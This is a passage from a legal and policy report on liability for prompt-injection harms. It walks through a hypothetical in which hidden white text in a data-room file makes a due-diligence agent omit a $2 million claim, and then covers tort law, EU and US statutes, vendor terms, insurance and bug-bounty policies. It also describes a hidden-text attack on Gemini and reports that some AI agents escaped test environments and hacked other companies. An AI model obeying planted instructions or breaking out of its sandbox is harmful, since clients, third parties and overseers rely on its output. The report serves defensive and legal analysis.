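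The firm might argue that the seller's side caused the loss by planting the text. A third party's deliberate wrongdoing can break the chain of causation between a careless act and a loss, but it usually doesn't if the defendant had a duty to guard against that same wrongdoing. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left the client's front door unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the door should have been locked to keep thieves out. Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, contains much the same rule.

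If the firm was at fault for failing to screen for hidden instructions, the white text in the distribution agreement is like the thief, because it is what the firm should have guarded against. If the firm was at fault for failing to read the litigation folder, the white text explains why the agent left out the claim, but the partner had to guard against omissions whatever their cause. The attacker's intent doesn't help the firm in either case.

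The firm's better defence is that it was not careless. If no reasonable check would have revealed either the hidden instruction or the distributor's claim, the firm would not have breached its duty of care, and the court would not need to decide whether the attacker's act broke the chain of causation.

### Proving that the breach made a difference

If the client bases its case on the lack of screening, it must show that the white text probably caused the omission. Rerunning the agent could provide evidence. Suppose the summary omits the claim in 90 of 100 runs with the text and 30 of 100 runs without it. Assuming the text never prevents an omission, it caused 60 of the 90 omissions in the runs that included it, or 67%. That meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the agent had omitted the claim in 60 of the runs without the text, the figure would be 33%, which would not meet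 the standard.

American courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about toxic chemicals. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares AI's causation problems with those in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch concludes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs targeted changes rather than a new system. The medical comparison works well here, though causation is easier to test with software because an investigator can run the agent again. The client could avoid the statistics by basing the case on the unread folder, since reading it would have revealed the claim whatever the agent did.

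The client also has to prove what it would have done if the memo had been correct. If the client would still have bought the manufacturer, and the seller would have cut the price by only $1.2 million, the firm's mistake cost the client $1.2 million, even though the distributor's claim cost $2 million.

### Dividing the loss when nobody finds the attacker

The attacker who added the white text is the most blameworthy party but may never be identified. States differ on who bears the attacker's share of the loss. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 30% to the firm and 10% to the vendor, assuming for now that the client can sue the vendor.

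| Rule | Firm pays | Vendor pays | Client bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Up to $2 million | Up to $2 million | Nothing, if either can pay |
| Separate shares, attacker counted | $600,000 | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| Separate shares, attacker left out | $1.5 million | $500,000 | Nothing, if both can pay |

Under joint and several liability, the client may collect the whole sum from either defendant but cannot collect it twice. A firm that paid more than its share could ask the vendor to contribute. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a party that negligently failed to protect someone from an intentional tort is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

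In Arizona, each defendant is generally liable only for its own share of the fault, and a jury can assign a share to someone who caused the harm deliberately. Juries do not always give that person the largest share. In *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix* (1998), an emergency operator gave a call for help too low a priority, and the caller was murdered. Arizona's Supreme Court upheld a verdict that put 75% of the fault on the city and 25% on the killer. A jury might similarly assign a large share of the fault to professionals paid to find problems.

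These rules mostly concern negligence, and a firm that has broken its contract with the client may be less able to reduce what it owes by a stranger's share of the blame. The rules also matter less if the client can show that the injected text came from the seller. A company can be liable for fraud that an employee commits while doing their job, even if its managers knew nothing. The data room's upload records might identify the account that added the distribution agreement. The seller would argue that it had disclosed the distributor's papers in readable form, and the client would reply that someone had tried to stop its lawyers' software from reporting them.

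### Why the vendor and developer are hard to sue

The client had no contract with the vendor or the developer, so it would have to sue them in tort. Tort law compensates pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or property damage) only in limited cases. This is partly because one careless statement can cost an unlimited number of people money, and partly because businesses can use contracts to decide in advance who bears a financial loss.

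Malpractice is one of the exceptions, so the client can sue its own lawyers. Negligent misrepresentation is another. Someone who supplies information to guide business decisions may owe a duty to a limited group of people who rely on it, even without a contract. The client could argue that the vendor knew law firms would use its summaries to advise buyers. The vendor would reply that it sold a tool to lawyers, who were supposed to check the results, and that it did not know who their clients were. The vendor has the better argument on these facts, and the developer is even further removed from the client.

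The parties are therefore likely to recover their losses through their contracts. The client sues the firm, the firm claims against the vendor, and the vendor may claim against the developer, unless a liability cap blocks one of these claims. By contrast, if an injection corrupted a hospital's tool and injured a patient, the rule on economic loss would not stop the patient from suing the vendor, because the injury is physical.

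### Which company answers for the agent

In law, an agent is a person who has authority to act for someone else. Software can't be an agent in that sense because it isn't a legal person, but courts still have to decide which company is liable for the software's output.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned the liability of the company that deploys the software. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that the passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, and Air Canada refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded damages of about C$650, or C$812 with interest and fees.

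*AI and Liability*, a Schneier on Security essay first published in The Guardian, says Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal used those words to describe what the airline's position amounted to, and rejected that position. The essay reasonably concludes from the case that companies may owe a duty of care for their chatbots' performance.

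The passenger's loss was purely financial, and the tribunal allowed the claim as negligent misrepresentation. The law firm in the data-room case is in much the same position as Air Canada, because it gave its client an AI's answer as its own. The tribunal rejected the excuse that the software acted alone, but its decision doesn't bind other courts, and no outsider had tampered with the chatbot. If a stranger had planted the false rule in a page the chatbot read, the airline could have argued that reasonable care would not have prevented the error, and *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether that defence would succeed.

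In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the vendor of recruitment software, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

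*Mobley* gives the client little help, although the buyer's lawyers, like the employers in that case, delegated a traditional part of their job. The statutes in *Mobley* expressly cover an employer's agents, and Congress wrote them to protect job applicants. No similar statute protects the buyers of companies. Even if the vendor were the firm's agent, the client would still have to show that the vendor owed it a duty to prevent a financial loss. *Mobley* is more relevant when a tool rejects an applicant's honest CV because of something planted in another document, provided that the rejection was discriminatory.

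The German ruling of June 2026 is the closest of the three to a case about outside text. According to Schneier on Security, the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and treated them as an expression of the company's own business. It rejected the argument that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. Google's software builds these summaries from other people's web pages, so a company that rewrites outside material with AI may not be able to shift responsibility to the people who wrote it.

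This reasoning would make it harder for a vendor to defend itself if its tool repeated a planted falsehood. But the ruling concerned summaries that Google published to the world, while a contract-review tool produces summaries for lawyers who have a professional duty to check them. A court could easily find that difference important. The essay also allows that the ruling might not stand. It argues more broadly that companies should answer for AI agents as they would for human staff, and that some uses may have to disappear if companies can't afford to do so. That argument supports the client's claim against the law firm better than its claim against the vendor.

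### Software as a defective product

Under American product liability law, a manufacturer may be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care, but the claimant must first show that the thing is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopaedia, and a US appeal court held that the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished earlier cases about aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. An AI legal assistant has something in common with both the book and the charts, because the customer buys a working tool whose output is information.

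Courts have begun to accept that AI software can be a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge let a product liability claim over a teenager's death proceed against a chatbot's developer. The client in the data-room case, however, would again face the economic loss rule, under which American product liability law generally does not cover a business's purely financial losses.

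The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly covers software, whether on the customer's computer or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier products. A tool launched before that date can come under the new rules if its maker later changes it substantially through an update.

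The Directive deals with attackers more directly than most American cases do. A court must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when it decides whether a product is defective. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced. The Directive's introduction gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A maker of medical software, for instance, could not cut a patient's compensation by 60% because a hacker was 60% to blame.

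The patient would still have to prove a defect, although the Directive allows courts to presume one in some circumstances, such as when the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. Manufacturers may generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak in an injection case because researchers had already discovered the vulnerability, even if nobody knew how to remove it entirely.

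A company cannot claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, certain property damage and the loss of certain data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, and according to its introduction, pure economic loss does not by itself give rise to liability. Corrupted due diligence, tax advice or commercial code will therefore usually not be covered unless someone is hurt or loses private property or data. A business would have to rely on its contracts and on national law instead.

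### The AI Act and California's AB 316

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, but it doesn't give people who have lost money a claim for compensation. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those developer duties since August 2026. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must test them against attacks, protect them with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents.

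The duties most relevant to injection do not apply yet. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. It was due to apply to most such systems in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices. The high-risk list includes recruitment tools, so Article 15 will cover software that reads a doctored CV. The list also includes systems that assist judges, but not a private firm's due diligence assistant.

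A breach of the Act could still help a claimant indirectly. Under the new Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. National courts may also treat a breach of the Act as evidence of negligence. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so a business that loses money has no special EU rule to rely on.

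California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability, meaning liability without fault. According to the website Humanoid Liability, defendants can still argue, among other defences, that the AI did not cause the injury, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that the claimant was partly at fault.

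AB 316 is of limited use in injection cases. It would stop the vendor from arguing in a Californian court that the agent decided by itself to leave out the distributor's claim, but the vendor would more naturally argue that somebody else caused the omission, which AB 316 doesn't bar. The law would be more useful if nobody could find any planted text, because it would stop the vendor and the firm from blaming an unexplained decision by the software.

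### The dispute in Washington

By autumn 2026, US politicians from both parties wanted AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, but disagreed about whether this required new law. The immediate reason was a series of incidents in which AI companies' own agents hacked other organisations. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) describes models from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. By the end of September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

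The Trump administration preferred lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

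Existing law may not do what the administration expects. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that some legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, partly because both the developer and the user shape what a model does. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted without instructions. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as saying that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and nobody would be liable. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects when people on the libertarian right use it as an argument against regulation.

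Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. According to Hawley's outline in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), companies would be responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Reports conflict on whether the bill had been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that it had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described plans to introduce it. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced".

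The bill is about hacking, so it would probably not apply to an agent that left a lawsuit out of a summary. It could apply if planted text made an agent break into someone else's computer. The division between reckless design and reckless deployment would fit such a case poorly, because an outsider's instruction, a model that obeyed it and a firm that gave the model too much access might together cause the harm without any of the companies being reckless.

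In the week after the senators' announcement, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the CLAIM Act, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as draft legislation. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 7 October 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. This proposal is more relevant to the client in the data-room case, who is a third party to the developer, but it would help only if the final text covered money lost through bad advice.

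Two older proposals take different approaches. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for harm they cause, according to a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. Although the bill treats AI systems as products, one of its grounds for developer liability requires a failure to take reasonable care in design, according to its text on Congress.wiki. That section's heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer", a wider group than the EU Directive covers. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would place a duty of care on developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

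A federal bill could also change state law. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care with power to override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, such a law might displace AB 316 but leave ordinary malpractice claims alone, since malpractice rules are not specific to AI.

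### For and against strict liability for developers

The debate often confuses two forms of strict liability. Someone who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, may have to pay for the resulting harm however careful they were. A manufacturer can also be liable without proof of carelessness, but only if its product was defective. For a design defect, many American courts require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, a test that closely resembles the Hand formula. A developer could avoid liability for an injection by showing that no reasonable design would have stopped it.

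The case for strict liability rests partly on the $2,000 of expected loss that remained after screening. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Under negligence, an innocent client bears the remaining loss even though others profit from the tool. Strict liability would shift that loss to the developer, which could spread it across its customers through the price.

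The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, argues that victims cannot see the design, training and safety choices they would need to know about to prove negligence. This applies quite strongly to an injection, because only the developer knows in detail what it did to make the model resist planted text. The institute also argues that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. Its companion model bill would treat frontier models as products under state law and includes both developers and deployers in the "value chain" behind a harm.

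AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that relying heavily on tort law might be premature while norms are still forming, and that judges without technical expertise could push AI development in unintended directions. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, though he qualifies that view somewhat.

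The developer's limited control is a stronger objection in professional work. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same model was much easier to attack in one vendor's coding editor than in another's. The developer does not choose the documents or decide who checks the memo. It also doesn't know how much money depends on an answer, since a summary costs it about the same to produce for a $5 million purchase as for a $5 billion one. A developer that had to insure every deal might raise prices for everyone or refuse to serve law firms. The firm and its client know the stakes and can pay for more checking when a deal is large.

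Ramakrishnan's *Yale Journal on Regulation* article comparing strict liability with negligence treats misuse of AI separately from AI malfunctions. Injection is hard to place because it involves both. A seller who hides an instruction misuses the lawyers' tool, and the tool malfunctions by following it. The developer can therefore be seen as another victim or as the maker of a defective product, depending on whether one emphasizes the misuse or the malfunction.

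How much choice the injured person had seems a better guide. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a patient whose hospital uses AI without the patient's knowledge. Strict liability has most to offer a patient who suffers a physical injury, cannot inspect the model and never agreed to the risk. LaCasse reports that Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, advised Hawley's subcommittee to adopt strict liability for serious physical injury or death. The corporate buyer may not have known about the tool either, but it chose and paid a professional adviser to protect it from this sort of loss, so the case for making the developer pay without fault is much weaker.

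### Who would pay for the missed claim

The table applies each rule to the data-room case, assuming that the attacker remains unidentified and leaving aside any limits in the parties' contracts.

| Doctrine or law | Who would probably pay the client | Main reason or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice, in negligence or contract | The law firm | It owed the client a duty, and the claim was in readable papers |
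| Fraud | The seller, if its employee planted the text | The client must prove who did it |
| Negligence claim against the vendor or developer | Probably neither | The loss is purely economic |
| *Moffatt* | The law firm | A company answers for AI statements it passes on; no attacker was involved |
| *Mobley* | No one | It depends on anti-discrimination statutes |
| German ruling on Google | Possibly the vendor, in Germany | The ruling concerned public search summaries |
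| American product liability | No one | The loss is purely economic |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | No one | The client is a company and lost only money |
| EU AI Act | No one | It gives no right to compensation |
| California's AB 316 | No one by itself | It removes one defence from an existing claim |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | No one | It concerns hacking and is not law |
| Trahan draft | Possibly the developer, if enacted | It would have to cover financial loss |

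## Contracts, insurance and vendor policies: how companies place the loss in advance

The client in the data-room case would probably recover its $2 million from the law firm. How much of that the firm could pass on depends on the tool's license terms and the firm's own insurance. Vendors decide in advance which injection flaws they will treat as defects, and industry groups publish tables that assign prevention tasks. These documents often assign responsibility for a hidden instruction in a file the customer uploaded to different parties.

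### What developers and vendors promise

A business that builds on Claude accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* unless it negotiates other terms. The customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose, including whether a person should review them first. It also accepts that factual statements in outputs may be "false, incomplete, misleading" or out of date, and must warn its own users to check them independently. "Incomplete" matters in the data-room case because everything in the agent's summary was correct. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and expressly declines to promise that outputs are accurate or complete.

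OpenAI's May 2025 standard business agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging their accuracy, but promises that the service will work, in all material respects, as its documentation describes. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add a section that makes users responsible for what agents do on their behalf. Users must also provide oversight that fits the task and its possible consequences, including by reviewing the agents' actions and communications.

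Harvey sells an AI assistant to law firms for work that includes due diligence. The assistant runs on Claude, according to Anthropic's *Legal AI platform*, so a law firm contracts with Harvey, which in turn contracts with a developer. Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) describes the product as a research tool whose output is not legal advice and may be incomplete. But Harvey promises more than Anthropic does. It warrants that the service will match its specifications and that Harvey will provide it in a "professional and workmanlike manner".

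| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Harvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; "as is" | Works materially as documented | Matches specifications; workmanlike service |
| Claims the company will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer must cover | Those related to its inputs, or to prohibited uses | Those related to its content, its applications or a breach of the agreement | Those relating to its inputs or uploaded documents |
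| Usual limit on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees or $250,000, whichever is greater |

The second and third rows concern indemnities, which are promises by one party to cover the other's costs if an outsider sues. None of the three companies indemnifies customers for corrupted output as such. Their indemnities could cover an injection only if it caused an intellectual property claim, for example if planted text made a coding agent copy somebody else's protected code into a client's product. Even then, Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's inputs, which would probably include the file with the planted text. OpenAI excludes customers who ignored or switched off relevant safety features.

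The companies will accept large liabilities for output when the risk is copyright infringement. OpenAI's indemnity for infringing output has no cap. A likely reason is that the developer chose the training data and can estimate how often it will lead to a lawsuit, whereas an injection arrives in a document the developer has never seen. Customers also pressed for copyright protection when generative AI was new, and they may not yet have pressed as hard for protection against injection.

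Cognition makes a coding agent, and its *Enterprise Terms of Service* impose the duty to evaluate output in almost the same words as Anthropic's. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as a way for developers to shift liability to users. OpenAI's terms of use, for instance, prohibit tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A lawyer who signs the memo meets that condition and becomes the obvious person to sue.

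### The data-room loss under one vendor's terms

Suppose the law firm had used Harvey on its published terms. It has paid the client $2 million and wants the money back.

The firm must first show that Harvey broke a promise. Harvey warrants that its service matches its specifications, so the firm would check whether those specifications include ignoring hidden text or reporting every dispute in a folder. If they don't, the firm would have to argue that a workmanlike service would have screened for white text. That argument isn't hopeless, because the precaution is cheap and well known, but Harvey warns in the agreement that output may contain errors or be incomplete.

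The next obstacle is a clause that excludes indirect and consequential losses, "including" lost profits and "other economic loss". The firm would argue that a payment to its client is a direct result of the faulty summary. Harvey could reply that the payment is an economic loss, which the clause names. The wording supports either reading, since the list may only give examples of indirect losses. Arbitrators would have to decide, usually in private. Anthropic and OpenAI also require arbitration, so courts are less likely to publish decisions on whether a firm or its supplier bears this kind of loss.

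If the firm won on both points, it would reach the cap:

Most the firm can recover = the greater of 12 months' fees and $250,000

A firm that paid $150,000 a year for the tool could recover $250,000 and would bear the other $1.75 million. One that paid $400,000 could recover $400,000 and would bear $1.6 million. The cap applies to all claims combined, so a second corrupted memo would not raise it. It doesn't apply to liability that the law forbids companies to limit, and the agreement lists gross negligence as an example. A vendor that had known for months that its tool followed instructions hidden in white text, and had done nothing, might therefore lose the cap's protection.

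Harvey accepts twice as much liability for a data breach caused by its own failure to meet its security obligations, up to two years' fees (at the latest annual rate) or $500,000. If an injection made the agent send the seller's contracts to a stranger, the firm might be able to claim under this higher limit. An injection that makes the agent leave out a lawsuit exposes no data, so the ordinary cap applies, even if the omission costs far more.

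The indemnity could make the firm's position worse. Under Harvey's terms, the customer must defend Harvey against any outsider's claim "arising from or relating to" the documents it uploaded, which include the distribution agreement with the white text. If the client sued Harvey directly and managed to get past the rule on pure economic loss, Harvey could ask the law firm to pay the damages and legal costs. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the clause, read literally, would put the whole loss on the firm. The firm would object that the client's claim was about Harvey's software, not the document. American courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly provides for it, so the firm might win.

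The developer, Anthropic, has a similar clause in its standard terms. If those terms governed its relationship with Harvey, Harvey would have to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the inputs of Harvey's users. Harvey could then try to recover that cost from the law firm under the indemnity in Harvey's own terms. The firm could therefore end up paying for claims against either technology company, while the cap would limit what it could recover from Harvey.

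A large law firm with a big order can negotiate these published terms. Harvey is a young company that may want prestigious clients enough to accept a higher cap, though the results of such negotiations are rarely public. A small practice has more need of a vendor's promise because it is less able to test the tool, but it is probably less likely to get one because it has less bargaining power.

The standard allocation has some merit because the law firm knows the stakes of each deal better than Harvey does and can buy insurance for mistakes in legal work. However, the firm cannot see or change how Harvey extracts text from a file, and a low liability cap may give Harvey less reason to improve it.

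### Which insurance policy would pay

The firm can then turn to its insurer. Businesses usually buy several kinds of liability cover, and lawyers on each side of a claim may describe the same event differently to argue that a policy does or doesn't cover it.

| Policy | What it normally covers | The data-room loss |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions (E&O) | Claims that professional work was careless | Probably covered, unless the policy excludes AI |
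| Cyber | Security failures, data breaches and the cost of responding | Doubtful, because nobody stole data or disabled a system |
| General liability | Injury, property damage and some other harms, such as libel | Not covered, because the client lost only money |

A professional liability policy written before generative AI became common probably doesn't mention it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, meaning the policy neither promises to pay for AI losses nor excludes them. This helps the law firm here because the client's complaint is ordinary malpractice. The partner missed a claim in the litigation folder, and the policy is meant to cover that sort of mistake whatever tool the partner used.

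A cyber policy may not cover the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that covers "unauthorized access to a Computer System". The seller was entitled to put documents in the data room, and the law firm itself gave them to the agent. An insurer and a policyholder could reasonably disagree about whether the white text in those documents gained unauthorised access to anything.

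Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats, including indirect prompt injection, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently classified each combination as expressly covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. They worked mainly from insurers' public materials and treated a threat as covered if a product page named it. Because the actual contract may cover less, they describe their count of express cover as an upper bound. They conclude that insurers are sorting AI risks by type. In its public materials, Munich Re emphasises models whose performance declines over time, a risk it has insured since 2018. Armilla, which launched a product backed by the Lloyd's market in April 2025, emphasises hallucination and wider AI liability.

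### New exclusions and new cover

The best-known AI exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers. Its parent company, Verisk, described three of them in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest, CG 40 47, stops a general liability policy from covering injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. A narrower version excludes only "personal and advertising injury." The third applies to liability for products and completed work (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025).

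These forms would not affect the law firm, because a general liability policy would not have covered the client's financial loss anyway. They could matter a great deal if an injection led to a physical injury. Suppose planted text causes a coding agent to put a fault in a factory machine's software, and the machine crushes a worker's hand. The software company might expect its products liability cover to pay. But ISO defines generative AI to include systems that create code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) reports that courts read "arising out of" broadly and require only some causal connection. The insurer could then refuse to pay even if a programmer had carelessly approved the faulty code.

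Insurers choose whether to add these forms, which have been available since January 2026. *What construction companies should know*, a note from the broker Gallagher, reports that CG 40 47 has begun to appear on policies. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, had seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. But McMullin thought some would hesitate, because businesses now use AI everywhere and a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell.

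An exclusion that the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced in 2025 for errors-and-omissions and other policies is a much greater threat to professionals. According to Insurance Journal, it applies to the use of AI, content created with AI, a policyholder's failure to identify content that a third party made with AI, and breaches of any legal duty concerning the use of AI. If the law firm's professional policy contained this wording, the insurer would have a strong argument for refusing to pay any of the $2 million. The firm could answer that the partner's real mistake was failing to read the litigation folder, but a court that interprets the connection to AI broadly might not accept that.

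A firm in that position would have a capped claim against its vendor and possibly no insurance, while remaining fully liable to its client. The firm would be wise to check for the exclusion at each renewal. Professional policies normally cover claims made while they are in force, so an exclusion added this year could remove cover for advice given last year.

Other insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Coalition, which specialises in cyber insurance, has added AI-specific events to its definition of a security failure, citing "persistent concerns about prompt injections". An earlier Coalition endorsement also referred to AI causing a failure of computer security. Coalition gives the example of an attacker who tricks a hospital's assistant into revealing patients' records. A cyber policy can pay for the investigators and lawyers the hospital would then need, and for notifying patients.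 The data-room omission is harder to fit into this cover. Even if the white text counts as a security event, the client is suing over bad legal advice, which cyber insurers commonly leave to the professional policy.

Cowbell's *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage* lists prompt injection and data poisoning among the threats and warns that many older cyber policies do not address AI incidents. Cowbell has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells coverage that does. Fenwick, a law firm, finds that where policies did not mention AI, insurers are adding exclusions more often than express cover.

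Express cover may also be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a policy with a $5 million limit that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. If the law firm's professional policy had that sublimit, the firm would still have to pay $1.5 million itself. A silent policy with the full limit would be worth more to the firm, at least until the insurer added an exclusion.

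Besides lacking past claims to study, insurers face the risk of many claims at once. They normally rely on policyholders having accidents at different times, but hundreds of firms may use the same model, and one fault in it could produce claims from many of them. Leung and colleagues consider this the clearest new problem in insuring AI. An injection attack that works on one firm's assistant might work on every other firm that uses it, but the attacker still has to get the text into each firm's documents. A poisoned public website or code library could reach many firms, whereas white text in one seller's data room affects one deal.

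If the law firm's insurer pays the client, it can usually take over the firm's claim against the vendor. It gets no better rights than the firm had, so the same cap applies. Under Harvey's published terms and an ordinary professional policy, the firm's insurer would therefore bear most of the $2 million. The firm would pay its deductible, and the vendor might pay part of the loss.

### Whether vendors treat injection as a flaw

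Contracts and insurance determine who pays after a loss, while a vendor's disclosure policy affects whether anyone fixes the weakness beforehand. The policy sets out which flaws outside researchers should report, how to report them and whether the company pays a reward, called a bug bounty. A company that excludes injection from its policy can still fix injection flaws, but researchers have less reason to look for them.

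Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They collected 168 disclosure documents, and the other 96 companies had no reporting channel. They then read what each document said about AI and traced earlier versions of the 48 policies that mentioned it.

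The companies fell into three groups. Forty-six (17%), typically model developers, were proactive and explained which AI problems they wanted to hear about. Another 115 (44%), typically makers of AI applications, had a policy that didn't mention AI. The remaining 103 (39%) were classed as "restrictive", a label that can mislead because most had no reporting channel and only a few had a policy that excluded AI reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) presented the same sample in a conference poster, so the figures still describe policies up to August 2025.

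Few policies took a position on injection. Ten accepted reports of it and four rejected them, so 71% of those that took a position accepted them, but about 250 companies said nothing specific. One policy accepted reports of hallucination and six rejected them. Even a policy from the most permissive group accepts reports of a certain kind of attack only when the model's output "is used to change the state of a victim's account or data". A summary that leaves out a lawsuit changes neither, so a researcher who reported the data-room attack under such a policy might learn that it did not qualify.

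Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI problems of all kinds. Seven described the behaviour as expected, eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, and five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably. Two said such issues were difficult to fix, including OpenAI, which said they "cannot be fixed directly". GitHub accepted some low risks as a trade-off between security and convenience.

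The argument that injections are hard to prevent is stronger for some injections than for others. No vendor can make a model recognise every planted instruction, but ordinary code elsewhere in the product can remove invisible characters, keep a password out of the agent's reach or require approval before the agent sends a message.

Google's response to a hidden-text attack on Gemini shows the difference. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) relays a report that the researcher Viktor Markopoulos used text invisible to the user to make Gemini recommend a malicious website as a good place to buy a phone. Google reportedly classed this as social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person, rather than as a security bug. Markopoulos found that Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had protections against the same technique, so Google could hardly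 argue that the flaw was unavoidable in language models. Leaving the problem to users was also unreasonable in this case, because they could not see the text they were supposed to distrust.

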